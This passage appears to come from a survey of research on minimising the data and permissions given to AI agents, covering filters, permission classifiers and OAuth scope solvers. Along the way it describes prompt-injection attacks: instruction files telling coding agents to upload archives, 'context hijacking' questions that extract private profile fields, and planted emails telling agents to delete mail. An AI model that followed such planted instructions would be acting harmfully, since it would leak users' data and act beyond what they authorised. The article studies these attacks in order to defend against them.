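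These are strong results, but they come from simulations with 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that simulated tools return a narrower range of results than real ones, so a tool that looks dispensable in the sandbox may matter in real use. In training the predictor, they also assumed that an extra tool never makes success less likely, much as Good's theorem assumes for information. They concede that this is sometimes false for real models, because more tools give them more ways to go wrong.

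One of the alternative tool lists that PRISM proposed in the bug-report case let the assistant comment on existing reports but not create new ones, even though removing the tool for creating them had cut success to 8%. This proposal is hard to explain, and an administrator would be wise to test a proposed list before adopting it.

### What a failed run proves

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to permissions. Code repositories often contain a file of instructions for coding agents, and an attacker can add a line telling the agent to upload a project archive before it does anything else. *Aletheia* extracts the permissions that the file requests, removes one at a time, and reruns the task with the instructions unchanged. If the resulting code passes the same tests, the task didn't need that permission.

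The software also has to check that removing a permission removes some access. If one permission covers a single file and another covers the whole folder, the agent can still read the file after the first is removed, so a successful run doesn't show whether the agent needed the file.

*Aletheia* flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in its test and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 each. Every test used the same small task, renaming a function, so almost any network access was plainly unnecessary. Larger tasks with vaguer requirements would be harder to judge.

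Shi and colleagues are careful about what such tests can establish. If an agent has two editing tools, it can still work after losing either one, but it may not after losing both. This is the same problem as with the city and the employer. A failure is also weaker evidence than a success, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of time for reasons unrelated to the missing permission.

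Before interpreting any agent's results, *Permission Denied* (2026) tests whether each task is possible under its strictest policy. The researchers replay the task's known correct solution under that policy and, if it no longer works, try to write one that does. If either solution works, an agent that fails the task did not fail because the policy made it impossible.

Researchers have run similar experiments on information already in the agent's context. *Agent-Omit* (2026) deleted the tool result from a single step of a simulated shopping task and let the agent continue. For some steps, this did not reduce accuracy. *TraceBench* (2026) asked agents to find the cause of faults in streams of measurements. Removing the background description of the system lowered accuracy by 20 to 32 percentage points, while removing the labelled examples made little difference. Without the background, the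 agents usually produced more text overall, perhaps because they were trying to work out what they hadn't been told.

### Why there is more than one minimum

The minimum found in each of these experiments depends on the model, the standard of success and the wording of the task. In the deposit example, the state and the date are enough for a model that knows California's rule, but a model that doesn't know it also needs the text of the law.

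The minimum can also depend on the lowest score considered acceptable. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the text and data of scientific studies, asked it to build a simple predictive model for each, and then removed material in stages. The median score was 0.88 with all the material. Removing text from the paper reduced it to 0.83 and then 0.82, and removing rows of data reduced it to 0.80 and then 0.62. Claude therefore needs all the material if the lowest acceptable score is 0.85, but can do without much of the text and some of the data if it is 0.80.

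A vague request can leave it unclear what the user has authorised. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) took tasks of the form "read file X and follow the instructions" and wrote versions that spelled out the instructions. Its system is designed to allow the resulting actions for the explicit version and block them for the vague one, although both describe the same task.

Even with all of this fixed, several answers may be minimal. In the deposit example, "a city in California" and "a California state agency" both supply the state, and neither reveals strictly less than the other. The search returned the first because of how the comparison model ranked them.

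A set of permissions is minimal for a task if it is sufficient and no other sufficient set allows only part of what it allows. A task can have more than one such set, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) measures how often this happens, using the tables in which Microsoft and Google publish what each permission covers. In Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to Microsoft 365, 30% to 33% of tasks had two or more competing minimal sets. For Google's services the figure was 3.2%, probably because Google's permissions are finer. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the rates for agents' real work could be quite different.

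Reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, is one such task.

| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to BigQuery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| Read-only access to Google Cloud | 565 | 61 | 27 |

(By Xu's count, the "read-only" permission does cover 61 operations that change something.) Someone worried about leaks would choose the first permission, and someone worried about damage would choose the second. Software that computes the smallest permission also has to choose, usually by a rule that nobody has examined.

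Minimal permissions for the same task can differ widely in what else they allow. In Microsoft Graph, either of two minimal permissions lets an application list and create certain access grants. One allows 11 types of operation and the other allows 355, yet Microsoft gives both the same risk level.

Xu also offered six frontier models a mixture of minimal and larger permissions and told them to choose the one that granted the least extra access. The models chose a minimal permission 99% of the time, which would earn a nearly perfect score on existing tests of over-privilege, but chose the permission with the fewest operations only 74% of the time. In 22% of cases, another option was at least as good as their choice on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. That seems right when the options carry different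 kinds of risk, although a user who already approves everything without reading it would gain little from a longer list.

### The task has to run before anyone knows what it needed

To find the minimum for a message, Zhou and colleagues first send the whole message to the model, because they need the full answer for comparison. If the model belongs to an outside company, that company has then received everything the search was supposed to protect. The method therefore can't protect the message it is analysing, but it can measure how much people overshare and produce examples from which a smaller model on the user's own device could learn.

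Experiments on agents are also difficult because an agent's actions have real effects. Testing the clinic-booking assistant 27 times on the live system could book the same appointment 27 times. The experimenter needs a copy of the clinic's system that resets after every run, and most companies don't have such copies of the services their agents use. PRISM gets around this by running its experiments in advance. When a new task arrives, software reads only the description and assigns one of the existing roles. It chose the right role 94.6% of the time, but a task unlike any in the experiments may not fit an existing role.

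The alternative is to estimate the need without running the task. *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs* (2026) does this for questions about photographs. A small language model on the user's side reads the question, without seeing the picture, and estimates whether answering it requires each of eight kinds of sensitive content, such as faces, licence plates or medicine labels. Each estimate is based on how likely the model is to answer "yes" rather than "no", and the researchers chose the cut-off points by trial on development data. They warn that the estimates are not true probabilities that the content is necessary.

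A guess about what access a task needs can refuse something necessary (an *under-grant*) or allow something unnecessary (an *over-grant*). *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that in earlier tests, frontier models made both mistakes when setting permissions before a run.

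## Removing data before the agent sees it or sends it on

A *minimiser* is a component that acts on such a guess by removing or blurring data before an agent sees it or sends it on. A minimiser working on a live task usually can't test a guess and try again, as the search through 27 versions of a message could, so it needs a rule for deciding which items may pass. Most designers say they base that rule on *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy.

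### When a flow of information is appropriate

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum argued that protecting privacy means obeying the norms of the setting in which someone collects or passes on information. Her later article *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes each flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which it passes. For example, the person may have to consent, the recipient may have to keep the information confidential, or the law may require the disclosure. A flow respects privacy if all five parameters fit the norms of the setting.

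Suppose a patient's assistant tells a skin clinic in confidence about the patient's rash. This flow is appropriate, but changing any of its parameters can make it inappropriate.

| Parameter changed | New flow |
|---|---|
| Sender | The patient's employer tells the clinic about the rash |
| Recipient | The assistant tells the patient's employer about the rash |
| Person concerned | The assistant tells the clinic about a rash that the patient's friend has |
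| Type of information | The assistant tells the clinic the patient's bank balance |
| Terms | The assistant tells the clinic about the rash, and the clinic may sell the information |

Nissenbaum's theory does not treat any type of information as private in itself, and she rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy or data minimisation. In her view, a tenant who gives a landlord details of their finances loses no privacy, because people expect this when renting. Such norms can also be bad, so she judges them by whose interests they serve, by wider ethical and political values, and by the purpose of the setting. For example, patients who fear that their records will reach employers may lie to their doctors, which defeats the purpose of medicine.

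Minimisers generally apply a narrower test: whether the task needs the item. The two tests can give different results. If an online job application can't be submitted without the applicant's medical history, the history is necessary for the task but still inappropriate to send. A patient who tells the receptionist they are nervous shares something unnecessary but appropriate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine papers that apply contextual integrity to language models and objected that several replace social norms with simple directives such as "share information that aids the task". They are right that this is a different standard. It is probably popular because it is much easier to implement in software.

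### Choosing the data before the conversation starts

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), one of the papers they criticised, is the starting point for most later designs. It begins with an ordinary agent that holds a user's whole profile and decides, question by question, what to tell an outside party such as a restaurant. The model reads the outsider's question when deciding, so an attacker can write a question that describes invented circumstances in which disclosure would be right. The paper calls this *context hijacking* and compares it to phishing.

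Training a model to resist such questions is difficult because nearly every item in the profile is appropriate to share with someone. A model can't be trained to withhold a diagnosis from everyone, as it can with a bomb recipe, because the user's doctor may need it.

AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. After the user states the task, the first model reads it along with a general privacy directive and the profile, checks each field in turn, and passes on only the fields that the task justifies. The second model then talks to the outsider using only those fields. Nothing the outsider writes reaches the first model, so even with a persuasive question the outsider can extract only what that model has already passed on.

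The group tested this on 20 invented profiles, each with 26 fields ranging from social security number to favourite food, and eight tasks, such as booking a table or answering a doctor's office. Each test was one question about one field. The table shows results for two of the four models on an easier subset of 20 fields and six tasks. "Shared" is the percentage of appropriate information the agent gave, and "withheld" is the percentage of private information it protected.

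| Agent | Shared, ordinary question | Withheld, ordinary question | Shared, under attack | Withheld, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, no filter | 98.9 | 94.4 | 98.2 | 45.2 |
| Gemini Ultra, filter | 88.7 | 97.2 | 87.3 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4, no filter | 79.6 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 31.4 |
| GPT-4, filter | 78.9 | 97.0 | 88.9 | 86.8 |

A single manipulative question reduced the unfiltered Gemini agent's protection from 94% to 45%, while the filtered agent stayed at about 97%. With ordinary questions, the filter raised Gemini's protection by less than three percentage points and lowered its usefulness by ten points. The filter is therefore worth using mainly when someone may be trying to deceive the agent.

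Under attack, the filtered GPT-4 agent still disclosed 13% of the private items. The outsider could not influence the selection, so most of these disclosures presumably came from private fields that the selecting model had wrongly let through. On the harder fields and tasks, the filtered Gemini agent shared only 77.2% of the appropriate information in response to ordinary questions.

These scores depend on labels that Gemini Ultra itself produced and the researchers then checked. The labels allow someone to tell a job interviewer their holiday preferences, on the grounds that the employer has to schedule shifts. But they forbid giving a home address in any of the eight tasks, including a doctor's appointment, where a real clinic would probably ask for one.

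### Filtering the screen

Agents that operate websites often run on a company's servers, which may receive a structured list of every button, text box and message on the user's screen. *Minim* edits this list on the user's device before it leaves. A specialised model gives each element two scores from 0 to 10. *Sensitivity* measures how risky the content is in general, and *necessity* measures how much the current task needs it. Fixed thresholds then determine what happens:

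remove the element if *necessity < 1*

blur it if *necessity ≥ 1* and *sensitivity ≥ 5*

keep it if *necessity ≥ 1* and *sensitivity < 5*

Suppose a notification with a login code appears while the agent is answering an email. The code might score 10 for sensitivity and 0 for necessity, so Minim removes it. If the user has asked the agent to log in, the same code might score 10 for both. Minim then replaces the digits with a placeholder, so the data sent to the remote model shows that there is a code but doesn't include the digits.

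During training, the penalty for a wrong necessity score is the size of the error multiplied by

*1 + λ × (sensitivity / 10) × (1 − necessity / 10)*

When *λ* is 1, an error on a login code that the task doesn't need counts twice as much as an equal error on a completely harmless label. Training therefore puts the most weight on avoiding errors where an unnecessary disclosure would do the most harm.

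The researchers tested Minim on 662 page-task pairs, using shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages to which they had added passwords, codes and private notifications. Minim preserved 99.3% of the buttons and input boxes that the tasks needed, and 94.9% of all needed elements. The researchers measured leakage by multiplying the sensitivity of each exposed but unneeded element by the length of its text, then adding up the results. Minim reduced this total to 10.1% of the full page's total.

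Filtering by sensitivity alone, by keeping the least sensitive 20% of elements, preserved only 4% of what the tasks needed, because most harmless elements on a page are also irrelevant. Keeping the most necessary 20% preserved 94.5% but leaked twice as much as Minim. Minim passed on fewer elements, about 12% of the page, which must explain some of its advantage over that rule.

All of these figures describe which elements survived, not whether an agent could finish its task with the reduced page. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for agents that operate a phone by looking at screenshots. A language model on the phone's side reads the user's request once and lists what the task needs. For each screenshot, other software finds the pieces of text and images, masks some of them by default according to the type of screen, and reveals those that match the list. If the user asks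 the agent to post their cat photos, the remote model should see the cats but not the family pictures beside them.

On 28 tasks with planted private details, CAPED reduced a weighted measure of leakage from 0.766 to 0.268 in the runs that succeeded. Hiding only text reduced it to 0.752, so anonymising text evidently leaves most of the leakage from screenshots in place. The agent completed 64 of 116 ordinary phone tasks with CAPED and 77 without it.

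Part of the difficulty is finding the private items in a picture. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on screenshots in which people had marked every private item, along with its type, its risk level and whether the task needed it.

| What the model had to do | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether the screenshot contains anything private | 89.0% | 63.3% |
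| Find a given private item | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Find it and label its risk, type and necessity correctly | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The last row is a harsh standard, because a filter could mislabel the type of a private item and still mask it. The middle row is more worrying, since a filter can't mask an item it hasn't found. Minim doesn't have to find the items because its list already separates the elements.

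### Rewriting what the agent sends

An agent also discloses information when it calls a tool. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what the weather will be like near their oncologist at a named cancer hospital. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and full street address, although the service needs only the city. Li and Xu gave 20 everyday requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting calls contained unnecessary private details. Explicit instructions to protect privacy lowered the share to 36% for GPT-4o but only to 76% for Llama.

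ToolMinimize intercepts each call the agent writes before it reaches the tool. It first looks for private details, using text patterns and a list of revealing institutions such as cancer hospitals, and calculates how much the call would compromise privacy. It then compares each field with the tool's published description of its inputs to determine what the tool needs. Finally, it rewrites the call by deleting details, making them more general, shortening them or replacing them with dummy values.

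The privacy cost is

*Σ sensitivity × exposure × unnecessary*

for all the private details found. *Sensitivity* runs from 1 to 4. *Exposure* runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data-protection contract. The last factor is 1 if the tool doesn't need the detail and 0 if it does. In the weather request, the hospital's name costs 4, the street address 3 and the postcode 3, for a total of 10. After ToolMinimize changes the location to "New York, NY", the cost is 0. Like Quist's arithmetic, the formula assumes that harms simply add up, and Li and Xu acknowledge that it ignores combinations such as a name beside a diagnosis.

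On 307 calls written by three live models, ToolMinimize reduced this cost by 81.2% to 92.0%. The paper reports "100% task validity", meaning only that the rewritten calls had the right format and kept every field marked as necessary. When Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, 16 produced results equivalent to the originals. The four failures were all map requests from which the filter had removed a required address. Of 50 scenarios that they had not designed the software around, only 60% passed even the validity check.

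The reported reductions also count only the details that the software detected. Its basic version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and adding a language-processing tool raised this to 73.9%. Identifiers that it misses are left out of the measurement both before and after rewriting, so the true reduction is smaller than the reported one. The software also wrongly flagged private details in 4 of 20 harmless scenarios and rewrote 10% of them.

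### Where each filter sits

The position of a filter determines whose access it limits.

| Filter | Who gets less data | What the filter has to read | When it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirGapAgent | The model that talks to outsiders, and so the outsiders | The task and the whole profile | Once, before the conversation |
| Minim | The remote model | The task and every element on the page | Before each page leaves the device |
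| CAPED | The remote model | The task and every full screenshot | Once for the task, then for each screenshot |
| ToolMinimize | The company that runs the tool | The call and the tool's description | Before each call |

ToolMinimize doesn't change the agent's own context. The weather service doesn't receive the information about the oncologist, but the agent still has it and may repeat it in an email or save it to memory. Minim limits what the remote model receives but doesn't check what that model later sends to others. A user could install both, since they filter data at different points, but each would add a risk of removing something the task needs. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) identify the planned *interceptors* in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, as a convenient place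 for such filters. These control points can inspect or change traffic in both directions.

The timing of data removal also involves a trade-off. AirGapAgent selects the data before the outsider has written anything, which protects the selection from manipulation but means it can't be based on what the outsider will ask. ToolMinimize runs once it is clear exactly which tool will receive which detail, but by then the agent has already read everything. Minim evaluates each page after it has loaded, so its input may include text that an attacker wrote. Its threat model excludes planted instructions.

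### Why blurring can work where deletion fails

Deleting an item hides both its value and its existence from the agent. Replacing it with a placeholder hides the value but keeps the structure the agent needs. To fill in a login page, for example, an agent has to know that there is a box for a code and which button submits it, even if other software supplies the digits.

Minim's designers tested deleting every element that the filter would have blurred. The share of needed elements that survived fell from 94.9% to 90.5% overall, and from 99.3% to 96.5% for buttons and boxes. Leakage fell only from 10.1% to 9.9%.

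In another test, which showed all the blurred elements in full, leakage was still only 10.1%. The leakage measure misses most of what blurring protects, because it counts only elements the task doesn't need, while the filter blurs elements it classifies as necessary. The experiment therefore shows how much deletion reduces usefulness, but not how much privacy blurring adds.

A more general value can replace a precise one if the task doesn't depend on the detail that is lost. A weather forecast depends only on the city, so "New York, NY" is as good as a street address. Generalizing the address would not work for directions, which require the exact destination.

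Blurring works less well when the recipient is a person who can ask questions. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, had seven models draft replies for users with something to hide, such as an employee who wants a day off for an interview at another company. A simulated recipient asked two natural follow-up questions, and another model read the whole exchange and guessed the secret. The researchers multiplied privacy by usefulness to get a score from 0 to 1.

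| What the reply does with the secret | Average score | Increase in exact guesses after the follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| No special protection | 0.694 | 6.2 points |
| Leaves it out | 0.730 | 8.3 points |
| Makes it more general | 0.664 | 11.8 points |
| Replaces it with a plausible alternative | 0.764 | 3.9 points |

General replies did worse than no protection. Xiao and colleagues explain that a vague answer narrows the possibilities and shows that the sender is withholding something, which invites another question. The scoring exaggerates this weakness a little, because it counts a correct guess at the category as half a leak and a general reply often states the category.

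Replacing the secret with a plausible alternative had the best average score because the replies were more useful, but leaving the secret out leaked less with all seven models. An assistant that tells the user's manager about an invented dental appointment has also lied in the user's name, and the score doesn't penalise this. Generalising is safer in a request to a weather service, where naming only a city raises no questions, than in a letter to a manager.

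### What the filter has to read and cannot foresee

A filter usually has to read data before it can remove what an agent doesn't need. Minim and CAPED are designed to do both on the user's side. The AirGapAgent tests used a large commercial model to select the data, so if its provider ran it remotely, the provider would receive the entire profile. ToolMinimize has an optional layer that uses GPT-4o to judge whether each private detail in a message is essential. This layer catches unnecessary details in the text of emails, which the basic version treats as wholly necessary, but it exposes those details to another model.

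Concentrating the data in a filter can still be worthwhile, because the filter has a narrower job than the agent and doesn't have to communicate with third parties. But AirGapAgent's protection from manipulation also depends on the assumption that the user's own data is trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable for a profile of 26 short fields. A real mailbox is full of text written by other people, and one of the eleven emails that the clinic-booking assistant found could contain an instruction aimed at the filter.

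A filter also depends on an accurate description of the task. Bagdasarian and colleagues repeated their test, replacing the full description with a general area such as "health care" or "recommendations". The share of private fields the filter withheld fell from 89.6% to 56.9%. It fell from 94.3% to 34.8% for film recommendations but stayed at 100% for the doctor's appointment. Users often give agents short, vague requests, and Kochar and colleagues write that working out what data such a request requires is still an unsolved problem.

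None of these filters guarantees that a private item stays private. If a filter protects each item with 97% probability and its errors are independent, the chance that it protects all of 50 private items is only about 22%. Real errors probably cluster, because a filter that misjudges a field once is likely to misjudge it again. Even so, a good average on single questions is weak assurance for an agent that works all day. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that the older privacy methods behind these designs were meant for a single release of data, but an agent discloses information over many steps. Minim judges each page separately, without tracking what earlier pages revealed.

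An agent may find that it needs more information after it has started work. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that nobody can know in advance which documents an agent will use, because the model decides what to look up as it works. Suppose the skin clinic replies to the booking request by asking whether the patient takes blood thinners. The filter passed on only a name, a date of birth and a referral number, so the agent can't answer. AirGapAgent would refer the question to the user, and *MaskClaw* (2026), another filter for screenshots, offers "Ask" as well as "Allow" and "Mask".

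CAPED also tries to anticipate such needs. When a request such as "check my latest order" has no specific target, CAPED marks the need as open-ended and relaxes its masking within the relevant app. This lets the agent look for the order, but the remote model may also see older purchases the user never asked about.

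## Working out permissions and retrieval from the task description

These filters act on data that an agent's connections already supply. A company can also decide, task by task, which connections the agent should have. Permissions by job role are too broad for this, since someone in finance holds every permission that finance work might require, whatever task they are doing. But because an agent's task arrives as text, software can work out a set of permissions for that task before the agent starts.

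Enforcing such a set is fairly easy once somebody has written it down. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested five small language models on 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, with hostile instructions planted in what the models read. Each time a model chose an action, the test submitted the same request under a broad credential and under credentials limited to the task. The models chose actions outside the task in about a third of their decisions, 2,054 times in all. Of those actions, 1,649 ran under the broad credential and none ran under the limited ones. No permitted request failed under the limited credentials, but the test did not check whether the agents finished their tasks correctly. Hagverdiyev also wrote the limits by hand, which avoids the harder problem of deriving them from a task description.

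### A ceiling, a classifier and the price in refused tasks

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, the independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan tested software that works out an AI agent's permissions from the task description. The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. A *role ceiling* lists everything the user's department may ever use. A classifier reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. A short set of rules then forbids certain pairs of permissions.

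The data come from Noyan's earlier *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026). A language model wrote 600 tasks for an invented company with six departments, and a separate pass labelled each task with the fewest permissions it required, out of 15. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of 31 points. The classifier, a small model with 355 million parameters, was trained on 500 of the tasks and tested on the other 100.

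| What each task receives | Average exposure left | Share of exposure closed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 31 points | 0% |
| The department's ceiling | 22.35 points | 27.9% |
| Whatever both the ceiling and the classifier allow | 4.85 points | 84.4% |

The score in the last column rises with every permission removed, even one the task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The ceiling raised the classifier's own score from 84.2% to 84.4% only by removing permissions that two tasks required.

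On average, only about half a point of the remaining 4.85 was surplus access and the rest was necessary, so the classifier could not reduce exposure much further without stopping more work. Over-grants and under-grants are therefore better measures of its quality. The next table compares the classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that received six worked examples and no special training.

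| | Noyan's classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that received something they did not need | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks refused something they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Average surplus exposure | 0.63 points | 1.12 points |

Noyan prefers the specialised classifier for a security gate because an attacker can use an over-grant but gains nothing from an under-grant. That reasoning suits a company whose staff can quickly approve a missing permission. Where nobody is available to do so, one task in five would fail. (With only 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 30%.)

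Both models give each permission a confidence score, and the system grants the permission if the score exceeds a cut-off. Raising the cut-offs reduces over-grants but increases under-grants. Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for deployment that required fewer than 10% of tasks to be refused something they needed and a precision of at least 0.90, so roughly nine in ten granted permissions would be necessary. No setting met both conditions. The strictest setting gave the classifier a precision of 0.94 but under-granted 27% of tasks. Haiku's most generous setting under-granted 10% of tasks, but its precision was 0.70. A variant that left decisions about external email to a fixed list had a precision of 0.94 and under-granted 18% of tasks.

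Noyan attributes the remaining errors mainly to the list of permissions. A single permission to read the database, which covers both harmless and confidential tables, accounted for 34% of the surplus exposure. Splitting it would probably reduce over-grants. The case for splitting is weaker for under-grants, because they were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions. A longer list would also give the classifier more chances to make mistakes.

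### What the forbidden pairs block

The third check is meant to stop an agent from reading confidential data and sending it outside the company. Noyan derived three rules from the invented company's written policy.

| If an agent would have both | The rule removes | Exempt departments |
|---|---|---|
| Database reading and web requests | Web requests | Data and Analytics |
| Database reading and external email | External email | Data and Analytics, Security, Finance, Customer Success |
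| Uploaded files and web requests | Web requests | None |

The rules ran after the classifier and never removed anything, because no forbidden pair reached them. But the exemptions were essential, because without them the first two rules removed a permission from seven of the 100 test tasks, and six of those removals were mistakes.

Noyan then switched the classifier off to simulate an attacker bypassing it, and gave each agent everything its department's ceiling allowed. The rules now affected three departments.

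| Department | Exposure removed from the ceiling | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 31.1% |
| Security | 11.5% | 22.2% |

In each department, the whole reduction came from losing web requests. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both parts of the forbidden pair. For example, an analyst's agent that only had to fetch exchange rates would lose web access because every department's ceiling also included uploaded files.

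Noyan argues that a backstop shouldn't be judged by its effect on normal traffic, because its value shows only when the other layers fail. That is a fair point about testing, but blocking nearly a third of a department's tasks is too much for removing a seventh of its exposure. Noyan suggests applying the rules during the task instead, when an agent that has used one permission tries to use the other. This should let nearly all the blocked tasks run, but Noyan has not tested it.

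### Searching only what the task may use

An agent with permission to search the company's documents can retrieve any passage that resembles its query. Retrieval therefore needs its own limits, and the usual first step is to restrict it to what the user may read.

The software can apply those rights after the search or before it. Suppose a user may read 5% of a collection. If the software finds the 20 passages closest to the query and then removes the forbidden ones, about one will be left on average, and the best permitted passages may not have been among the 20. The software would have to fetch around 200 passages to end up with ten. The company could instead build a separate index for each role, but then it has to store eight copies of a passage that eight roles share.

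*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes designs between these extremes. One of them, HoneyBee, divides the collection into partitions, using extra storage to make searches faster. Some partitions still mix permitted and forbidden passages, so the search has to examine more passages in them. If a role may read most of the collection, it is more efficient to search a single index and then filter the results.

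These designs differ in the resources they use and in how many useful passages they find. Any of them can keep forbidden text from the model if the filter runs before the text enters the context. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of such defences, describes newer systems that check permissions again just before the model reads the results, and that filter individual names and other entities as well as whole documents.

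*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why checking the output is a poor substitute. In its experiment, blocking a model from copying its sources eliminated long verbatim passages, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

Liu and colleagues also reviewed 118 studies on protecting retrieval systems. Adaptive attackers recovered protected information in 38% of the studies that measured copied wording, but in only 4% of those that measured access control. Part of this gap may come from weak tests, since few studies used attackers who ask follow-up questions. Most also used general question-and-answer collections that contain little sensitive material.

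Cutting down the retrieved text can make answers much worse. In one reviewed system, which discarded passages outside a "safe" range of similarity to the query, a score for answer quality fell from 0.39 to 0.13. Another system missed up to 35% of the relevant results when names and similar details were replaced.

For a personal agent, filtering by the user's rights removes almost nothing, because the user may read all of their own mail and health records. Access has to depend on what the search is for. Database researchers have worked on this for years. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) describes "Hippocratic databases", which attach permitted purposes to data when an organisation collects it and check each query against those purposes. Later work arranged purposes in a hierarchy, so that a rule for "medical care" could also cover "booking a follow-up".

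According to Lahjouji and Colaco, access models of this kind can control rows, columns and documents. A column rule could release only a referral number. For free text, such as a doctor's letter, a retrieval system can at best return the relevant passage.

*AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for companies, combines the two tests. Its retrieval software would check whether this user, agent or workflow may use a document for the stated purpose, then allow, deny or redact it and log the reason. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) instead proposes that a permanent agent create a short-lived one for each task, with a filter between them that passes on only the data for that task. Both designs rely on software to determine what purpose a request in ordinary language serves and what data that purpose requires, which is difficult.

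Official guidance offers little help with this step. Data-protection rules tie the use of data to a purpose, but Kochar and colleagues observe that companies tend to define purposes as broadly as "improving services". They suggest that agents could minimise data according to the task the user has authorised. Industry advice is more practical but usually goes no further than defining roles. Microsoft's *Least Privilege for AI Agents* (2026) warns against running agents without a managed identity and role-based limits. According to Xu, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when necessary. The developer still has to work out which permissions to start with.

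### Predicting what a user would allow

Another approach is to learn from people's decisions. Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant saw 20 requests in areas such as travel, health and finance, and chose whether to share each item of data always, this time, not this time or never. A quarter of the requests included data that the task did not need.

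Participants were not good at judging what data the assistant needed. Only 3% never granted too much access, only 9% never granted too little, and nobody got every item right. When the assistant asked for unnecessary data that participants believed was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. They also withheld data that a task required, such as a social security number, which they refused to share in 46% of cases.

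The group then built software to predict the decisions. It combined a language model, given some of the user's earlier choices, with a recommendation method used by online shops, which finds other people who have made similar choices. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When it was limited to high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left 74.1% of the requests to the user.

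The data contained 5,244 approvals and 2,319 refusals, so a program that approved everything would have been right 69% of the time. For a user with no recorded choices, the group's software was slightly worse, at 66.9%. A history of one to four requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%. Even with the full history, the software approved 15% of the items that the user wanted to refuse.

The test also left out every answer in which the participant wanted to decide again next time. Those were more than half of all answers, and presumably the harder ones to predict. This part of the study used only data that the tools needed, so the 85.1% figure measures how well software can anticipate a user's wishes, but not whether it would catch an unnecessary request. Someone who is happy to share their whole calendar with a booking agent would train the software to grant more access than the task needs.

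### Reading the tool's specification or the user's sentence

MiniScope and PAuth avoid guessing at preferences. Both start from OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorize one program to act on their account with another. OAuth divides access into *scopes*, each allowing a fixed set of operations. A calendar service might have one scope for reading events and another for changing them.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, take the scopes from each service's public documentation. The agent submits a plan listing the operations it wants to perform, and a solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

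minimise *Σ cost(s) × x(s)*, with at least one chosen scope covering every operation in the plan

Here *x(s)* is 1 if the solver chooses scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and *cost(s)* is the number of operations the scope allows. Suppose a plan has to read a calendar's title and list its events. One scope allows reading the title and three other operations, a second allows listing the events and four others, and a third allows both and five others. Picking the smallest scope for each operation gives a total of 4 + 5 = 9, while the third scope alone gives 7. Such overlaps are common in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised by more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

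When the group asked language models to choose the scopes from the same plan, the best commercial models matched the solver 70% to 83% of the time, and open models matched it 20% to 34% of the time. The solver is evidently the better tool for choosing scopes once the plan is fixed. Using the solver, the group also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that had more access than their advertised tools required. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. Those scopes allowed it to change and delete mail, although it was described as read-only in the interface.

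MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests triggered a prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

MiniScope treats both the model and the plan as untrusted. If an email tells the agent to delete messages and the agent adds this to its plan, the solver will work out the smallest scopes for the attacker's version of the task. The user then has to notice that an agent writing a reply is requesting permission to delete. Once the user has approved a scope for sending mail, MiniScope doesn't restrict the recipients.

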